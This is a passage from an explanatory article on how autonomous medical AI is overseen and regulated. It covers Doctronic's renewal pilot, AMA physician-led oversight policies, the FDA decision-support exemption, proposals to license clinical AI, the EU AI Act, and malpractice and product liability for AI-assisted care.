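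Doctronic had reported that its AI's treatment plans agreed with clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 online urgent care cases. That comparison doesn't test whether the AI recognises when a prescription renewal has become dangerous, such as when a patient's kidneys have started to fail. Agreement can also be a weak test for renewals. If physicians approve nearly all requests, a program that approves every one will score well but miss every patient who needed a change.

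The state and the company don't appear to have published results on whether patients in the pilot were better or worse off. Those results should include harm from delays as well as from wrong renewals, since people also fall ill when they run out of blood pressure tablets. In a newspaper article about the pilot, quoted in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), Whyte wrote that trust in medicine "is not a feature" but the foundation. Publishing a record of the pilot's mistakes would be a good way to earn that trust.

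### The rules on human oversight

The policies the AMA adopted in June 2026 don't rule out every use of autonomous AI. The AMA opposes using AI in place of physicians when insurers decide what to cover. But in a separate action that Henry describes, delegates told the association to seek laws requiring autonomous and semiautonomous tools to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and to have auditable data showing they are safe and effective.

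A physician who orders an autonomous eye test could meet these conditions without interpreting the images, but an AI that patients consult directly could not meet them. The AMA can't enforce the conditions itself, because Congress, the states and the FDA make the rules.

US law already treats software differently depending on whether a professional stands between it and the patient. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions:

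- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It now generally won't enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, as long as only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

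The exemption requires that a professional be able to check the software's reasoning, but not that professionals do so or decide better as a result. A company can therefore avoid FDA review by adding a physician, though experiments suggest the physician may do little to catch the software's mistakes. An AI that acts alone faces more scrutiny even if it is more accurate. Stricter rules for autonomous systems make sense while their track record is short, but the difference in rules gives companies a reason to keep a physician in a nominal role.

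Existing device rules suit narrow products better than an AI that can discuss any illness. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considered assessing devices with generative AI much as physicians are assessed, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

Bressman and colleagues similarly proposed, in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025, licensing autonomous clinical AI the way states license clinicians. An AI would have to pass tests, practise under supervision, and then work only within a defined scope. A regulator could suspend its licence. A bill introduced in Congress that year would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it. The AMA's delegates haven't endorsed licensing but have asked for a study of it.

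Licensing an AI would require someone to define which patients it may treat alone, and supervised practice would produce the real-world evidence now missing. But a company can replace a model overnight, much faster than physicians change after they qualify. A fault in a widely used model could also harm people in every state on the same day, while a physician's bad habit affects only that physician's patients. Licences for AI would therefore need to require new tests after major updates and provide a quick way to withdraw a faulty version. Regulators could also test an AI far more extensively than a medical graduate, since it can answer thousands of test cases in an afternoon.

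The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't require a physician to approve every output, so an autonomous eye test could comply if someone properly supervised the service as a whole. It also doesn't require proof that the overseers improve the results.

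### Who is liable

US courts generally judge a physician by the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done in the same situation. In a 2019 article in JAMA, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this implies for AI advice. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 mg, and an AI recommends 20 mg for a particular patient:

- If the physician gives 20 mg and it harms the patient, the physician may be liable for departing from the standard.
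- If the physician gives 10 mg and the patient dies because 20 mg was right, the physician is probably not liable.

This makes it safest for physicians to follow the AI only when it agrees with usual practice, which is when it adds the least. If following a proven AI became the standard of care, the incentive would reverse, because physicians would need a good reason to override it.

Juries may hold doctors liable for disagreeing with an AI even before the standard of care changes. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% sided with the patient who sued, compared with 73% when the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. For a missed lung cancer, the shares were 64% and 79%. A radiologist who is fairly sure that the AI has marked a harmless scar therefore has a legal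 reason to order more tests. The experiment didn't test the opposite mistake, in which a radiologist follows a false alarm and the patient is harmed by an unnecessary procedure.

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, asked Wachter whether it is fair to make a physician the human in the loop for a system that has been right the last 20 times. When the system finally fails, the physician is "the one who's going to get sued", as Wachter retells it in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). A hospital that expects physicians to catch such rare errors should at least give them time to look.

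Since 2019, the AMA has said that developers of AI that acts alone should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. The company behind the autonomous eye test does so, and Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for its AI. This makes the party best able to prevent mistakes pay for them, but a patient may still have to show whether the software, the photographs or the clinic's follow-up was at fault.

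The European Union has made claims against developers easier. Its new product liability directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026, and a patient harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that the maker was careless. If the technology is too complex for the patient to prove the defect, a court may presume it. Physicians remain subject to each country's negligence law, so a patient could still sue both the maker of the AI and the physician who followed it.
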